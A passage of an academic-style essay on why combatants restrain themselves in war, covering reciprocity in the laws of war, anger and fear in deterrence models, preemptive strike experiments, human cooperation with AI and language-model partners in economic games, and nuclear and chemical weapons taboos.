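States can still dispute what a written list prohibits. In 1899 governments agreed at The Hague not to use projectiles to spread asphyxiating gas. When Germany released gas at Ypres in 1915, it used cylinders and claimed it had broken no rule. Britain and France then used cylinders too, and in February 1916 France became the first to fire gas shells, which the text plainly banned.

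Governments also have to control their soldiers. Morrow models the battlefield as a series of chance meetings in which each soldier decides whether to break the rules. His choice depends on how tempted he is to break them and how vulnerable he would be if only the enemy broke them.

For example, take a soldier who would rather not shoot an enemy who is surrendering. Suppose shooting leaves him 1 unit worse off whether or not the surrender is genuine, accepting a genuine surrender leaves him no worse off, and accepting a false one leaves him 3 units worse off. If q is the chance of a trick, restraint leaves him 3q units worse off on average, so he will shoot once q is above 1/3. In the Pacific during the Second World War, Japanese soldiers sometimes raised a white flag to lure Americans into the open. In response, American troops ignored white flags and stopped taking prisoners.

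Sparing civilians rarely exposes a soldier to this danger, so he has less reason to harm them out of fear. But civilians usually cannot hit back, and soldiers may be tempted to loot whatever the enemy army does. How soldiers treat prisoners therefore depends heavily on what they expect from the other side, while whether they spare civilians depends more on discipline and their own inhibitions.

### The record of compliance

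Morrow and Hyeran Jo tested the theory on wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case covers how one country treated one enemy on one issue, such as French treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. They covered nine issues, including gas, bombing, prisoners, civilians and the wounded. They had evidence for 947 cases, excluding declarations of war, and rated compliance as full in 41 per cent, high in 32 per cent, low in 21 per cent and absent in 6 per cent.

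Enemies tended to comply to a similar degree. Both sides were at the same level of compliance in 54 per cent of the comparisons, and within one level of each other in 93 per cent. If the two sides' conduct had been unrelated, the same totals at each level would have produced about 33 and 78 per cent, so the second figure is less impressive than it looks.

The two sides might also behave alike because an intense war makes both crueller. Morrow still finds reciprocity in a statistical model that accounts for the war's intensity and for each side's influence on the other. The timing is also consistent with reciprocity, since after one side's first violation, the other had about a five in six chance of committing its own within five days. As Morrow admits, this does not show that the second side was retaliating.

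Morrow found that when both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, responses to violations were between 28 and 162 per cent stronger, depending on the comparison, and full compliance was somewhat more common. These estimates allow for differences between issues. Without that adjustment, sides complied fully in 42 per cent of jointly ratified cases and 39 per cent of the others, but this comparison mixes issues with very different records, including aerial bombing, on which no treaty was in force. Compliance was worst where only one side had ratified. *Order within anarchy*, the book that grew out of the draft, also reports that joint ratification strengthens both compliance and reciprocity.

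It is harder to say that ratification causes the restraint. Governments that plan to mistreat prisoners have reason not to sign, as Japan's failure to ratify the 1929 convention suggests, so ratification may partly reveal existing intentions. Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) found that democracies that had ratified were more likely to comply, while ratification did not change how other governments behaved. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record in that analysis, partly because of their bombing campaigns, which makes it harder to attribute democracies' restraint to conscience alone. Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, a survey experiment, gives qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect the enemy to reciprocate.

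Compliance depended even more on the issue than on ratification. It was best on chemical and biological weapons, worst on civilians and second worst on prisoners of war. Morrow explains this order by how easily individuals can break the rules. A private cannot use gas unless his commanders give it to him, but he can shoot a prisoner or a civilian on his own. The enemy then has to guess whether the killing was policy or indiscipline, and a wrong guess can start a cycle of retaliation, as accidents do in tit for tat.

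However, in 57 of the 61 cases with no effective compliance, Morrow attributes violations to government decisions rather than to accidents or indiscipline. Sometimes the victim could not retaliate in kind. Ethiopia had too few aircraft to respond when Italy bombed its civilians, and China had no chemical weapons to match Japan's. In such cases the attacker may prefer unrestricted war to mutual restraint, and if so, it will not hold back even when w is 1.

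Morrow also looked for retaliation that crossed from one issue to another, such as killing civilians because the enemy had mistreated prisoners, but found no regular pattern of it. This fits Schelling's argument that limits hold best where they follow differences in kind, because a breach of one rule need not lead to breaches of the others.

The evidence that treaties help by making violations clearer is weak. In Morrow's draft, clear violations drew stronger responses than doubtful ones only when at least one side had not ratified the treaty. He had only ten cases of doubtful violations between enemies that had both ratified, too few to show whether clarity mattered there. He nevertheless concludes that states in general respond more strongly to clear violations.

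### Submarines, bombs and gas

Britain and Germany in the Second World War provide a closer comparison, because the same enemies tried to limit three kinds of warfare at once. Before the war, governments had condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of non-military targets and the use of gas. According to *Cooperation under Fire*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, the limits on submarine warfare broke down shortly after the fighting began and those on bombing lasted about a year, but neither side used gas against the other.

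Legro thinks limits held or failed mostly because of the cultures of military organisations, meaning their settled beliefs about how to fight. The German navy favoured submarine attacks on trade and the British air force favoured strategic bombing, while neither country's army had much enthusiasm for gas. His article *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* applies this idea to accidents. According to student notes on the article at Wikisum, Legro argues that a military uses an accident as a reason to escalate when doing so would lead to the kind of war it already wants to fight. On this account, how much a side forgives depends partly on which of its services the accident suits.

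Reciprocity can explain more of the pattern than this suggests. Britain depended far more on merchant shipping than Germany did, and Morrow judges that unrestricted submarine warfare favoured Germany even if Britain replied in kind. The threat of retaliation at sea was therefore weak from the start. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, writes that Germany refrained from using gas partly because many of the latest agents were not ready, conventional attacks were succeeding and raw materials were short. But he adds that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the armed forces.

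The Pacific war is better evidence for Legro, although the case comes from Morrow's draft. The United States began unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan shortly after Pearl Harbor, even though its supply ships were very exposed. Japan did not respond by turning its submarines against Allied merchant shipping. An American planner who relied only on the logic of reciprocal punishment would have expected Japan to retaliate in kind.

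### When the law forbids reprisals

Modern humanitarian law seems to outlaw much of what reciprocal punishment requires. The Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in the American Civil War, allowed reprisals under certain conditions. The Geneva Conventions forbid reprisals against prisoners and civilians and require states to respect the rules "in all circumstances", whatever the enemy does.

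There are good reasons to ban reprisals against prisoners. They fall on people who may have done nothing wrong and have no power over their government, and the enemy is likely to see them as new crimes. In 1942 Japan classed the bombing of its territory as a violation of international law and passed a law allowing it to execute captured airmen for it. One officer later testified that the law was meant to deter raids and frighten American mothers into opposing the war. On 15 August 1945, after hearing the emperor announce the surrender, he and other officers at Fukuoka beheaded 17 captured Americans. The raids had already ended, so the killings could not deter them. A court later convicted him of murder.

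Bryan Peeler tries to reconcile the ban with reciprocity in the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026). He distinguishes specific reciprocity, in which one enemy holds back because the other does, from diffuse reciprocity, in which a state keeps the rules without expecting an immediate return from its enemy. The state does this because it builds its reputation and supports norms it hopes to benefit from later. The Conventions try to limit specific reciprocity and rely more on diffuse reciprocity.

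In the repeated game, a ban on reprisals sets g to 1 for crimes against prisoners and civilians. To be deterred, an attacker who gains 1 from such a crime must then expect to lose at least as much in some other way, perhaps through a trial after the war or punishment by third parties. The enemy can still respond in some lawful ways, such as by stopping prisoner exchanges, and in some areas the law withdraws protection from those who abuse it for military advantage.

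Peeler cites clear examples of specific reciprocity in current wars, including the regular prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine and the temporary truces that the parties in Yemen negotiated to let in aid. But a prisoner exchange is weak evidence of restraint under threat, because each side gets its people back at about the same time and neither has to rely for long on the other's promise. It also shows little about how either side treated its captives. The Yemeni truces are closer to the repeated game, since each party could have attacked while the other held its fire.

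Diffuse reciprocity is much harder to detect. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some Americans argued that terrorists had forfeited the protection of the Geneva Conventions by ignoring them. Senator John McCain, a former prisoner of war, replied that the United States should keep to the rules so that it could still claim their protection for its own soldiers. Politicians do appeal to diffuse reciprocity, as McCain did, but his argument is not evidence of how often it changes what armies do. Morrow's data, which end in 1991, contain only seven cases in which a side chose to keep treating enemy wounded humanely despite frequent major violations by the other. United Nations forces did so in Korea, against both North Korea and China.

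## How anger and fear change the decision to attack

Reciprocal punishment restrains an attacker only if the victim will carry it out, and victims often have good reasons not to. Once an attack has succeeded, fighting back usually adds to the harm. In a repeated game, the victim can accept that harm to deter attacks in later rounds. But a devastating attack may leave no later rounds worth protecting, and then a calculating victim gives in. An angry victim may retaliate anyway, so an attacker who expects anger has a reason to hold back. Fear is a less dependable restraint, because a side that fears attack may strike first.

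### A threat that nobody would want to carry out

Suppose a victim loses 2 if it accepts an attack and 3 if it retaliates. A calm victim accepts the attack, so its threats to retaliate are not credible. Now suppose the victim is angry, and hurting the attacker is worth x to it. Its net loss from retaliating is then 3 − x, so it prefers to retaliate when x is greater than 1.

The attacker doesn't have to be certain that the victim will retaliate to be deterred. Suppose it gains 2 from an unpunished attack and loses 4 from a punished one, and let r be the chance that the victim retaliates. The expected value of attacking is 2(1 − r) − 4r, or 2 − 6r, which is negative when r is above 1/3.

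When deterrence fails, a vengeful victim loses 3, compared with 2 for a calm victim. If everyone attacks the calm victim, a reputation for vengeance is worth having only if it prevents more than a third of the attacks.

The same problem arises in longer wars. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, model war as a series of battles with a chance to negotiate before each one. Both sides want to settle as soon as they can, so neither can credibly threaten to fight on for long after a surprise attack. This reduces the losses an attacker can expect, and deterrence can fail even though each side knows everything about the other. They count 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 that ended short of total military victory. That fits their argument, though it does not show that any attacker counted on an early peace.

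### Anger as a commitment

In the late 1980s the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank argued that emotions can solve this problem. People in a rage do not stop to compare 3 with 2. If others can see this in advance, they leave hot-tempered people alone, and those people may then do better than calmer ones without having to fight. Frank thought guilt makes promises credible in a similar way, because someone who would feel terrible about cheating is safe to trust even when nobody could catch her. Both effects require other people to recognise the emotion, so Frank stressed signs that are hard to produce at will, such as facial expressions.

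Schelling pointed out that irrationality can be an advantage in a conflict. A rival who ignores his own losses is hard to coerce, and people tend to believe his threats.

McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, apply this reasoning to nuclear war. A country that has lost its cities cannot save them by destroying the enemy's, so a strictly rational government might not retaliate. They argue that the threat of retaliation is credible anyway, because everybody recognises that people want revenge. They distinguish revenge from tit for tat, which can be cold and proportionate. People take revenge because they expect it to feel good, whether or not it prevents the next attack. On their account, evolution favoured this desire because it deters attacks. Chimpanzees and bonobos retaliate too, which suggests that the tendency is at least 5 to 7 million years old.

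The theory can explain why states station a few advisers in an allied country. The advisers could not stop an invasion, but their deaths would make the country that sent them angry enough to fight.

Its application to nuclear weapons is hard to test, since no country able to retaliate with nuclear weapons has ever suffered a nuclear attack. A government can also make retaliation automatic, as McDermott and colleagues acknowledge, so that it doesn't depend on anger. And nuclear deterrence may need very little vengefulness. If the attacker in the example stood to lose 400 instead of 4, it would hold back even if it thought revenge very unlikely, as long as r was above 1/201, or about half of one per cent.

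### Turning down money

The best evidence that people retaliate at their own expense comes from the ultimatum game. One player suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues, 2003) reports that responders refuse offers of about 20 per cent of the sum roughly half the time, even though accepting any offer above zero would leave them with more money.

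Because refusals are this common, even a selfish proposer does better to offer half than to make a very low offer. A proposer who offers $2 out of $10 hopes to keep $8, but will average only $4 if half of such offers fail. An equal split, which is also the most common offer, almost always succeeds and leaves the proposer $5.

Sanfey and colleagues put 19 people in a brain scanner and showed them offers to divide $10, some apparently from people they had just met. The participants played each person only once and knew that their other partners would not learn their decisions, so they could not gain a reputation for toughness. They accepted every equal split and nearly every offer of $3, so a selfish proposer would have earned the most by offering $3. But they often rejected offers of $1 or $2 to deprive the proposer of the remaining $9 or $8.

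Responders in earlier experiments said that low offers made them angry, and the scans partly support this. The anterior insula, which responds to anger and disgust, was more active when people saw unfair offers, especially offers they went on to refuse. But it also responds to pain, hunger and thirst, so the scans alone would be weak evidence of anger.

People also differ widely in how often they refuse unfair offers. In *The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers*, 63 responders refused an average of 44 per cent of the offers that gave them the smaller share, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. They ranged from people who hardly ever refused to people who nearly always did. An attacker therefore has to guess which sort of person a stranger is.

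### Faked and misread anger

If anger protects people from attack, calm people have a reason to fake it. Suppose a quarter of potential victims are vengeful and always retaliate, while the rest never do. An attacker who cannot tell them apart estimates the probability of retaliation, r, at 1/4. This is below the 1/3 needed to deter an attack, so the attacker goes ahead.

Suppose that 90 per cent of vengeful people look angry, and so does a share f of the others. Among those who look angry, the proportion who will retaliate is 0.225/(0.225 + 0.75f), which is above 1/3 as long as f is below 0.6. Below that level, looking angry protects both vengeful people and bluffers. If more than 60 per cent of the others bluff, the attacker does better to ignore angry looks and attack everyone, including people who will retaliate.

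President Nixon tried something like this during the Vietnam War. He told his chief of staff, Bob Haldeman, that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. He predicted Ho Chi Minh would be in Paris within two days, begging for peace. McDermott and colleagues say the ploy does not seem to have worked. The North Vietnamese may not have believed it, or may have believed it and accepted the risk.

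Leaders may also wrongly believe that a rival who retaliates in a measured way is driven by vengeful hatred, and so miss a chance to compromise.

Even sincere anger can backfire, depending on why the other side might attack. Baliga and Sjöström contrast the game of chicken with the assurance game. In chicken, each side would rather yield than fight but hopes the other will yield first, so a show of toughness can make an opponent back down. In an assurance game, a side attacks because it expects an attack, so the same show of toughness can start a war.

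### Striking first out of fear

Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, an armed homeowner meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, perhaps for the same reason. Baliga and Sjöström call a war between states that starts this way a preemptive war. They distinguish it from a preventive war, in which a state attacks to stop a rival from becoming stronger over the years.

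The usual historical example of fear leading states to attack is 1914. The strategist Fred Iklé wrote that the powers mobilised and attacked mainly because each feared that waiting would let the enemy land a decisive first blow. The historian Fritz Fischer argued instead that Germany wanted to expand. The governments involved had to judge one another's motives within weeks, without the decades historians have had to study the crisis.

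The opening section showed how a few sides that would attack a peaceful rival can lead everyone else to go to war. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, this happens because striking first brings an advantage. As an example of their model, suppose two sides each hold half of a territory worth 100, and each loses 20 if there is a war. A side that attacks a peaceful rival has an 80 per cent chance of winning everything. If both attack, each has a 50 per cent chance. A side that attacks also suffers a further loss, c, which may reflect conscience or politics at home. Each side knows its own c, but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be anywhere from 8 to 29.

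| Average payoff to a side that | if the rival holds back | if the rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds back** | 50 | 0 |
| **Attacks** | 60 − c | 30 − c |

Attacking is better when c is below 10 + 20a, where a is the chance that the rival attacks. About one side in ten has a c below 10 and attacks whatever a is. Fear of those sides leads others to attack, which raises a and leads still more to attack, until everyone does.

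If a surprise attack instead succeeds only 75 per cent of the time, a lone attacker averages 55 − c and its victim 5, so attacking is better only when c is below 5 + 20a. Nobody's c is below 8, so nobody attacks a rival that is sure to stay peaceful. Even if everyone began by expecting certain war, only sides with a c below 25 would attack. Once the others realised this, fewer would attack, and so on until none did. Lowering the success rate of surprise attacks by five percentage points is therefore enough to change the outcome from certain war to certain peace. Real conflicts will not be so finely balanced, but the example shows why weapons that favour striking first are dangerous even to states that dislike war.

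A side can also prove that it is not about to attack by openly staying unmobilised. In a model by Andrew Kydd, which Baliga and Sjöström adapt, each side openly decides whether to mobilise, and only a side that has mobilised can then attack. With the original 80 per cent chance of success, only the 15 per cent of sides with the lowest costs now mobilise, and the chance of peace rises from zero to about 82 per cent. But an unmobilised side still has a one in ten chance of meeting a rival that attacks regardless.

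Such gestures reduce uncertainty about a rival's intentions, but fear has other sources. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes this uncertainty from errors in observing what a rival has done and from uncertainty about how the rival sees the situation. For example, Sparta might have mistaken a low-level Athenian commander's act for Athenian policy, or Athens might have expanded its navy without realising that Sparta would find this threatening.

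Observation errors are especially dangerous when there is little time to check them. In 1983 a Soviet early warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm and did not pass the warning on. He later called his decision "a guess", according to *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019).

### First strikes in the laboratory

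Experiments can separate fear from most other motives for attacking. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes a "preemptive strike game" that the psychologists Dora Simunović, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi published in 2013. Two strangers each received 1,500 yen and had 60 seconds to push a button if they chose to. Whoever pushed first paid 100 yen, cost the other player 1,000 yen and disabled the other's button. Nobody could make money by pushing, but almost half of the players pushed. When only one player had a working button, one person in 26 pushed it. Players could have acted out of spite in either version, but only in the first did they have reason to fear being attacked, so the researchers concluded that most of the attackers in that version had acted out of fear.

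In the summary of her thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic writes that players had no reasonable expectation that the other would want to attack. That seems unfair to the players. Suppose that when both push, each is equally likely to be first, and let a again be the chance that the other pushes. Holding back costs 1,000a on average. Pushing costs 100 if the other holds back and 550 on average if both push, or 100 + 450a overall, so pushing is the better choice once a is above 18 per cent. Nearly half of the players pushed, so anyone who pushed because they expected an attack was making a sensible choice, and their fear was justified because so many others shared it.

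The 2017 experiment repeated the game with 176 students at Hokkaido University, but a push now cost the other player only 500 yen. By the same calculation, pushing made sense only if a was above 1/3. The share who pushed fell to 19.3 per cent, below that threshold, so those who pushed were overestimating the danger. About 30 per cent of the men pushed and 5 per cent of the women. The researchers had also grouped the students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Students were as likely to attack a member of their own group as a member of the other.

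The players may not have needed to feel afraid, since a calm player who expected an attack would have had the same reason to strike. In *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023), people played a group version of the game and reported intense fear and hope when they faced a possible attack, but in the first of three experiments this did not change how often they struck.

Longer games produce more attacks. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs earn money over many rounds. In any round, a player could wipe out the other's earnings and ability to strike back. They found no players who attacked out of pure nastiness, but players strongly feared that others would. Trust between players reduced hostility considerably. In some conditions, fear led up to 80 per cent of players to strike, according to Abbink and colleagues.

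The 2019 experiment added an arms race. Pairs of students in Melbourne played 13 rounds, and in each of the first 12 they earned a few dollars and could buy a "rocket" for one Australian dollar. For AU$1.50, a player with more rockets could wipe out the other's past earnings and 90 per cent of their future ones. If both had the same number of rockets, a strike ruined both. Players who cared only about money, and expected each other to care only about money, would never have bought a rocket or struck.

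| Condition | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Each player sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Rockets are hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| One starts ahead, but the players can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

When players could see each other's rockets, one of them got ahead in 17 pairs. Nine of these leaders struck at once and four struck later. When the rockets were hidden, one player was ahead at some point in 16 pairs, but neither player struck in any of them. Not knowing whether a strike would ruin them seems to have deterred players better than seeing the other player's rockets.

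A clear lead could also prevent a strike. In the condition where one player started half a rocket ahead, 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were only half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs stayed at least one and a half rockets apart. In the trading condition, the two players could agree in each round on how to divide AU$7. If they agreed, their shares replaced their ordinary earnings of AU$1.70 to AU$3.40 each. A strike ended the trading for good. Players nearly always split the money equally, and the prospect of losing the trade kept many of them from attacking.

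Not all of these strikes came from fear. Three players struck in the last round of the visible-rocket condition, when they had nothing left to fear. Some players may have struck to save money, because destroying an opponent early could cost less than buying a rocket in every later round.

### Whether machines set off the same reactions

All of this depends on how people react to other people. Sanfey and colleagues also showed their participants offers from a computer. Participants refused low offers of $1 and $2 significantly less often from the computer than from a person, and the insula responded less. They may have been less angry, but they also had less to gain from refusing, because refusing the computer's offer took no money from anyone.

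It may matter more whether the machine is acting for a person. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked people to judge offers made by language models on a human's behalf. They thought refusing a low offer was equally appropriate whether it came from a model or a human. This suggests that delegating an unfair offer to a model does not make retaliation less acceptable, though people might act differently with their own money.

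Guilt seems to weaken more clearly than anger when the other side is an AI. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had Americans play one-round games for small sums with either a human or an AI partner. They described the AI as under development to reason like people, and it cooperated about as often as people did. In their trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. Most second players expected their partner to trust them, whether it was a human (79 per cent) or an AI (83 per cent). But while 75 per cent repaid a human's trust, only 34 per cent repaid an AI's.

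The second player gains 30 points by betraying the first, so guilt prevents betrayal only if it outweighs those 30 points. The first player should trust only if the chance of repayment is above 3/7. Trusting earned humans about 53 points on average, compared with 30 for the safe choice, but it earned the AI about 24. Relying on the norm was a weakness for the AI because people in the second role felt little guilt about exploiting the AI, and it could not retaliate.

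In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran two of the games with 600 people in Japan. The table shows the share who cooperated with each kind of partner.

| Game | Country | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust (second player) | Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | United States | 49% | 36% |
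| Prisoner's dilemma | Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | United States | 69% | 56% |
| Assurance game | United States | 86% | 80% |

The gaps in Japan were small and could be due to chance, though the study could have missed a modest difference. Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The American result for the assurance game was also not statistically significant. In that game, a player who expects the other to cooperate gains nothing by defecting. Most people did not attack a machine just to come out ahead of it.

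*The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 earlier experiments that also found people act more selfishly towards computer players. Recent experiments with language models have had more mixed results. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played a prisoner's dilemma, exchanging messages with a new partner before each round. Agents instructed to be fair while slightly favouring their own interest got as much cooperation as humans did. Selfish agents and agents that always cooperated got significantly less.

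Fair agents sometimes broke their promises, and Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most when agents did so occasionally. That is consistent with people exploiting a partner they think will tolerate anything. But each agent met a person for only one round, so it could not punish that person later. The best predictor of people's cooperation was what they believed other participants would do, and they expected others to cooperate most with fair agents. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found a similar pattern in anonymous groups, where the group's behaviour predicted cooperation and the label "human" or "AI" did not.

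Machines that can retaliate are in a stronger position. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. Each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, well above the 35 per cent needed for stable cooperation with these payoffs, according to the formula in the previous section. Yet people cooperated in only 49 per cent of rounds when they could not communicate with the model. A single chat before the first round raised this to 84 per cent, and chatting before every round added almost nothing.

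People who could chat before every round cooperated at least as much with the model as with another person, but apparently for different reasons. Their most common strategy was tit for tat with a person and unconditional cooperation with the model, perhaps because the model opened peacefully and rarely defected first. Once someone had defected, though, the model punished them for longer than people did. No human pairs played without chat, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have cooperated less with a machine than with a person if they couldn't chat.

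The human participants nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out only about half their threats to punish. In the example that opened this section, a 50% chance of retaliation would still have deterred the attacker.

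## Taboos on weapons and the opponents who count on them

Revulsion at a weapon can restrain an attacker even when nobody will retaliate. Researchers have looked for this inhibition mainly in the history of nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since August 1945, and of poison gas. They disagree about whether leaders feel an aversion to these weapons or simply expect to be worse off if they use them. The answer also matters to opponents, because a state that will not use its most destructive weapon is safer to attack.

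### From calculation to taboo

A taboo, in the original Polynesian sense, is a prohibition that people obey without weighing the reasons for it. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, quotes US secretary of state John Foster Dulles applying the word to nuclear weapons in October 1953: "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". Dulles wanted weapons the army could use on the battlefield. His complaint suggests that the prohibition already limited American policy, but that he saw it as a political obstacle and did not share the aversion.

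Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, gives the best-known account of how such an obstacle can become an inhibition. Her book of the same title examines four occasions on which American leaders considered using nuclear weapons: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. In 1945 few officials thought of the atomic bomb as forbidden. During the Korean War they were still weighing the consequences of using it again, and worried about how allies and Asian governments would react. Protest movements and governments without nuclear weapons kept condemning them as different in kind from other weapons, and later officials grew up with that view. By 1991, Tannenwald argues, most officials took it for granted that they would not use nuclear weapons against Iraq.

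Richard Price describes a similar process for gas in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1995). The 1899 ban on gas shells came before any army had effective ones, so many people regarded gas as illegitimate from the start and never accepted it as they did other new weapons.

The best historical evidence for inhibition comes from wars in which the enemy could not reply in kind. Price and Tannenwald (1996), in *The Culture of National Security*, list several in which armies still refrained from using chemical weapons, including the Korean War, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, and Vietnam (though American forces did use large amounts of tear gas in Vietnam). These cases count against the idea that armies refrain from using gas only because they fear gas attacks in return. But an army may also refrain because it fears its allies' reaction or has little use for the weapon. As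 an earlier section described, Legro explained restraint in the Second World War partly by armies' lack of interest in gas.

Paul uses the word "taboo" loosely, and most of his reasons for nuclear restraint are matters of prudence. Fallout could drift over neutral or friendly countries. A leader who used the bomb might become a pariah and would set a precedent for other nuclear states, a danger that Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has also stressed. In a later book, published in 2009, Paul preferred to call non-use a tradition. Tannenwald accepts that a view based on prudence is compatible with a taboo, since a convention against using such destructive weapons is plainly in most states' interest.

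Leaders can reject a weapon out of both inhibition and calculation. Colin Powell, the top American officer in the 1991 war, recalled in his memoirs that when Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, raised nuclear options, he replied that they were not going to let that genie loose. Cheney agreed but asked for a study anyway. It found that seriously damaging one Iraqi armoured division in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons, which convinced Powell that they were impractical. Powell's initial reply sounds like inhibition, but he also had this practical reason, and we can't tell which mattered from the decision alone because both led to it.

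The cleanest test of whether a taboo restrains a leader would be to offer a nuclear strike that nobody would ever discover. A leader inhibited by the taboo would refuse, while one who only weighed the consequences might accept. No real leader has had that choice, because nobody can hide a nuclear explosion.

### Asking the public to choose

Survey experiments avoid part of this problem by varying the benefits of a strike while holding other things constant. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran the first influential one in *Atomic Aversion* (2013), using a YouGov sample of Americans. Respondents read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and that the United States could destroy the site with either conventional or nuclear missiles. Both strikes would kill about the same number of civilians. When the two were equally likely to succeed, about 19 per cent of respondents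 preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance of success and the conventional one only 45 per cent, about half preferred the nuclear strike.

Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons. That is fair if a taboo is defined strictly, since people obeying one would not respond to the odds. But nearly half of the respondents still chose a conventional strike that was more likely to fail than succeed, even though failure could lead to a nuclear attack on the United States. Opponents of the nuclear strike mostly said they feared it would set a precedent that encouraged other states to use nuclear weapons later, and fewer cited revulsion.

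In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino gave Americans a version of the choice President Truman faced in 1945. Iran has attacked an American warship, the United States has invaded, and the invasion has stalled. The president can march on Tehran, at a cost of about 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent still preferred it when it would kill two million. In both versions, close to 60 per cent said they would approve if the president chose the bomb.

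Later experiments gave mixed results. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino extended the research to Britain, France and Israel in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), and again found that people became more willing to use nuclear weapons when these promised a military advantage. But *Too Brutal for War* found that Americans react strongly to the type of weapon. In its conjoint experiment, respondents judged imaginary strikes whose features varied independently, which let researchers separate aversion to a weapon from aversion to the deaths it would cause. The results showed a clear ranking among nuclear, chemical, biological, cluster, cyber and conventional weapons, and people made notable trade-offs because of it. This is closer to what Price and Tannenwald would predict, though an aversion that people will trade against other goals is weaker than a taboo in the Polynesian sense.

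*Nuclear Shibboleths* objects that much of this research sorts every answer into "rationalist" or "normative", which confuses different reasons for restraint. For example, a government may hold back because using the bomb would harm its own interests, and its enemy may separately doubt that it would carry out a nuclear threat. In IGCC's *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, an interview about the article, Colleen Larkin adds that researchers have studied the effect of emphasizing the legal consequences of nuclear use. If a reminder of the law can change people's answers, they were not obeying the norm automatically.

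Surveys are also limited because respondents know that nobody will die, and they have no staff, allies or place in history to think about. The experiments are good evidence that the public would not stop an American president from using nuclear weapons in some desperate situations, but much weaker evidence about whether the president would want to.

### General Marshall and the gas

Even a sincere inhibition can give way when it conflicts with another norm. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, studies a 1945 proposal by General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff. American troops were suffering heavy losses on Okinawa and expected worse in an invasion of Japan. According to Assistant Secretary of War John McCloy's notes of a meeting on 29 May, Marshall suggested using gas against isolated Japanese positions. He said the Americans need not use their newest gases and could drench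 an area, possibly with mustard gas, then stand back until the defenders were too sick to fight. He thought this was no less humane than using flamethrowers.

President Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first. But a general also has a duty not to waste his soldiers' lives, and Marshall could see gas as a way to fulfil that duty. Dolan draws on psychological research about protected values, which people normally refuse to trade for anything else. People tend to be outraged when offered money for such a value, but when two protected values conflict, they can regard the choice as tragic and still make it. Dolan argues that such a conflict can stop a taboo from restraining an individual.

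The United States did not use gas against Japan. Dolan suggests that the outcome in such cases may depend on whether other decision makers, and the wider society, see the same conflict. A taboo may therefore be more reliable in a government where several people must agree than in one where a single person decides. The case also helps explain the Mashhad result, because Sagan and Valentino set the lives of American soldiers against the prohibition in much the same way.

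### Attacking a state that has the bomb

If a taboo inhibits a state from using its nuclear weapons and its enemies know this, the weapons should deter them less. Tannenwald uses the taboo to help explain why American and British nuclear weapons did not deter China, North Vietnam, Argentina or Iraq. Wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states are common. Avey (2019), in *Tempting Fate*, counts 16 between 1945 and 2010, compared with 19 in which neither side had nuclear weapons.

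The similar totals do not show that nuclear weapons fail to deter. They do not account for how many pairs of states had a quarrel serious enough to fight over, or how often each pair would have fought without the bomb. A list of wars also leaves out every government that considered attacking a nuclear state and decided against it. The attackers' beliefs at the time are better evidence, and they differ across the three best-known cases.

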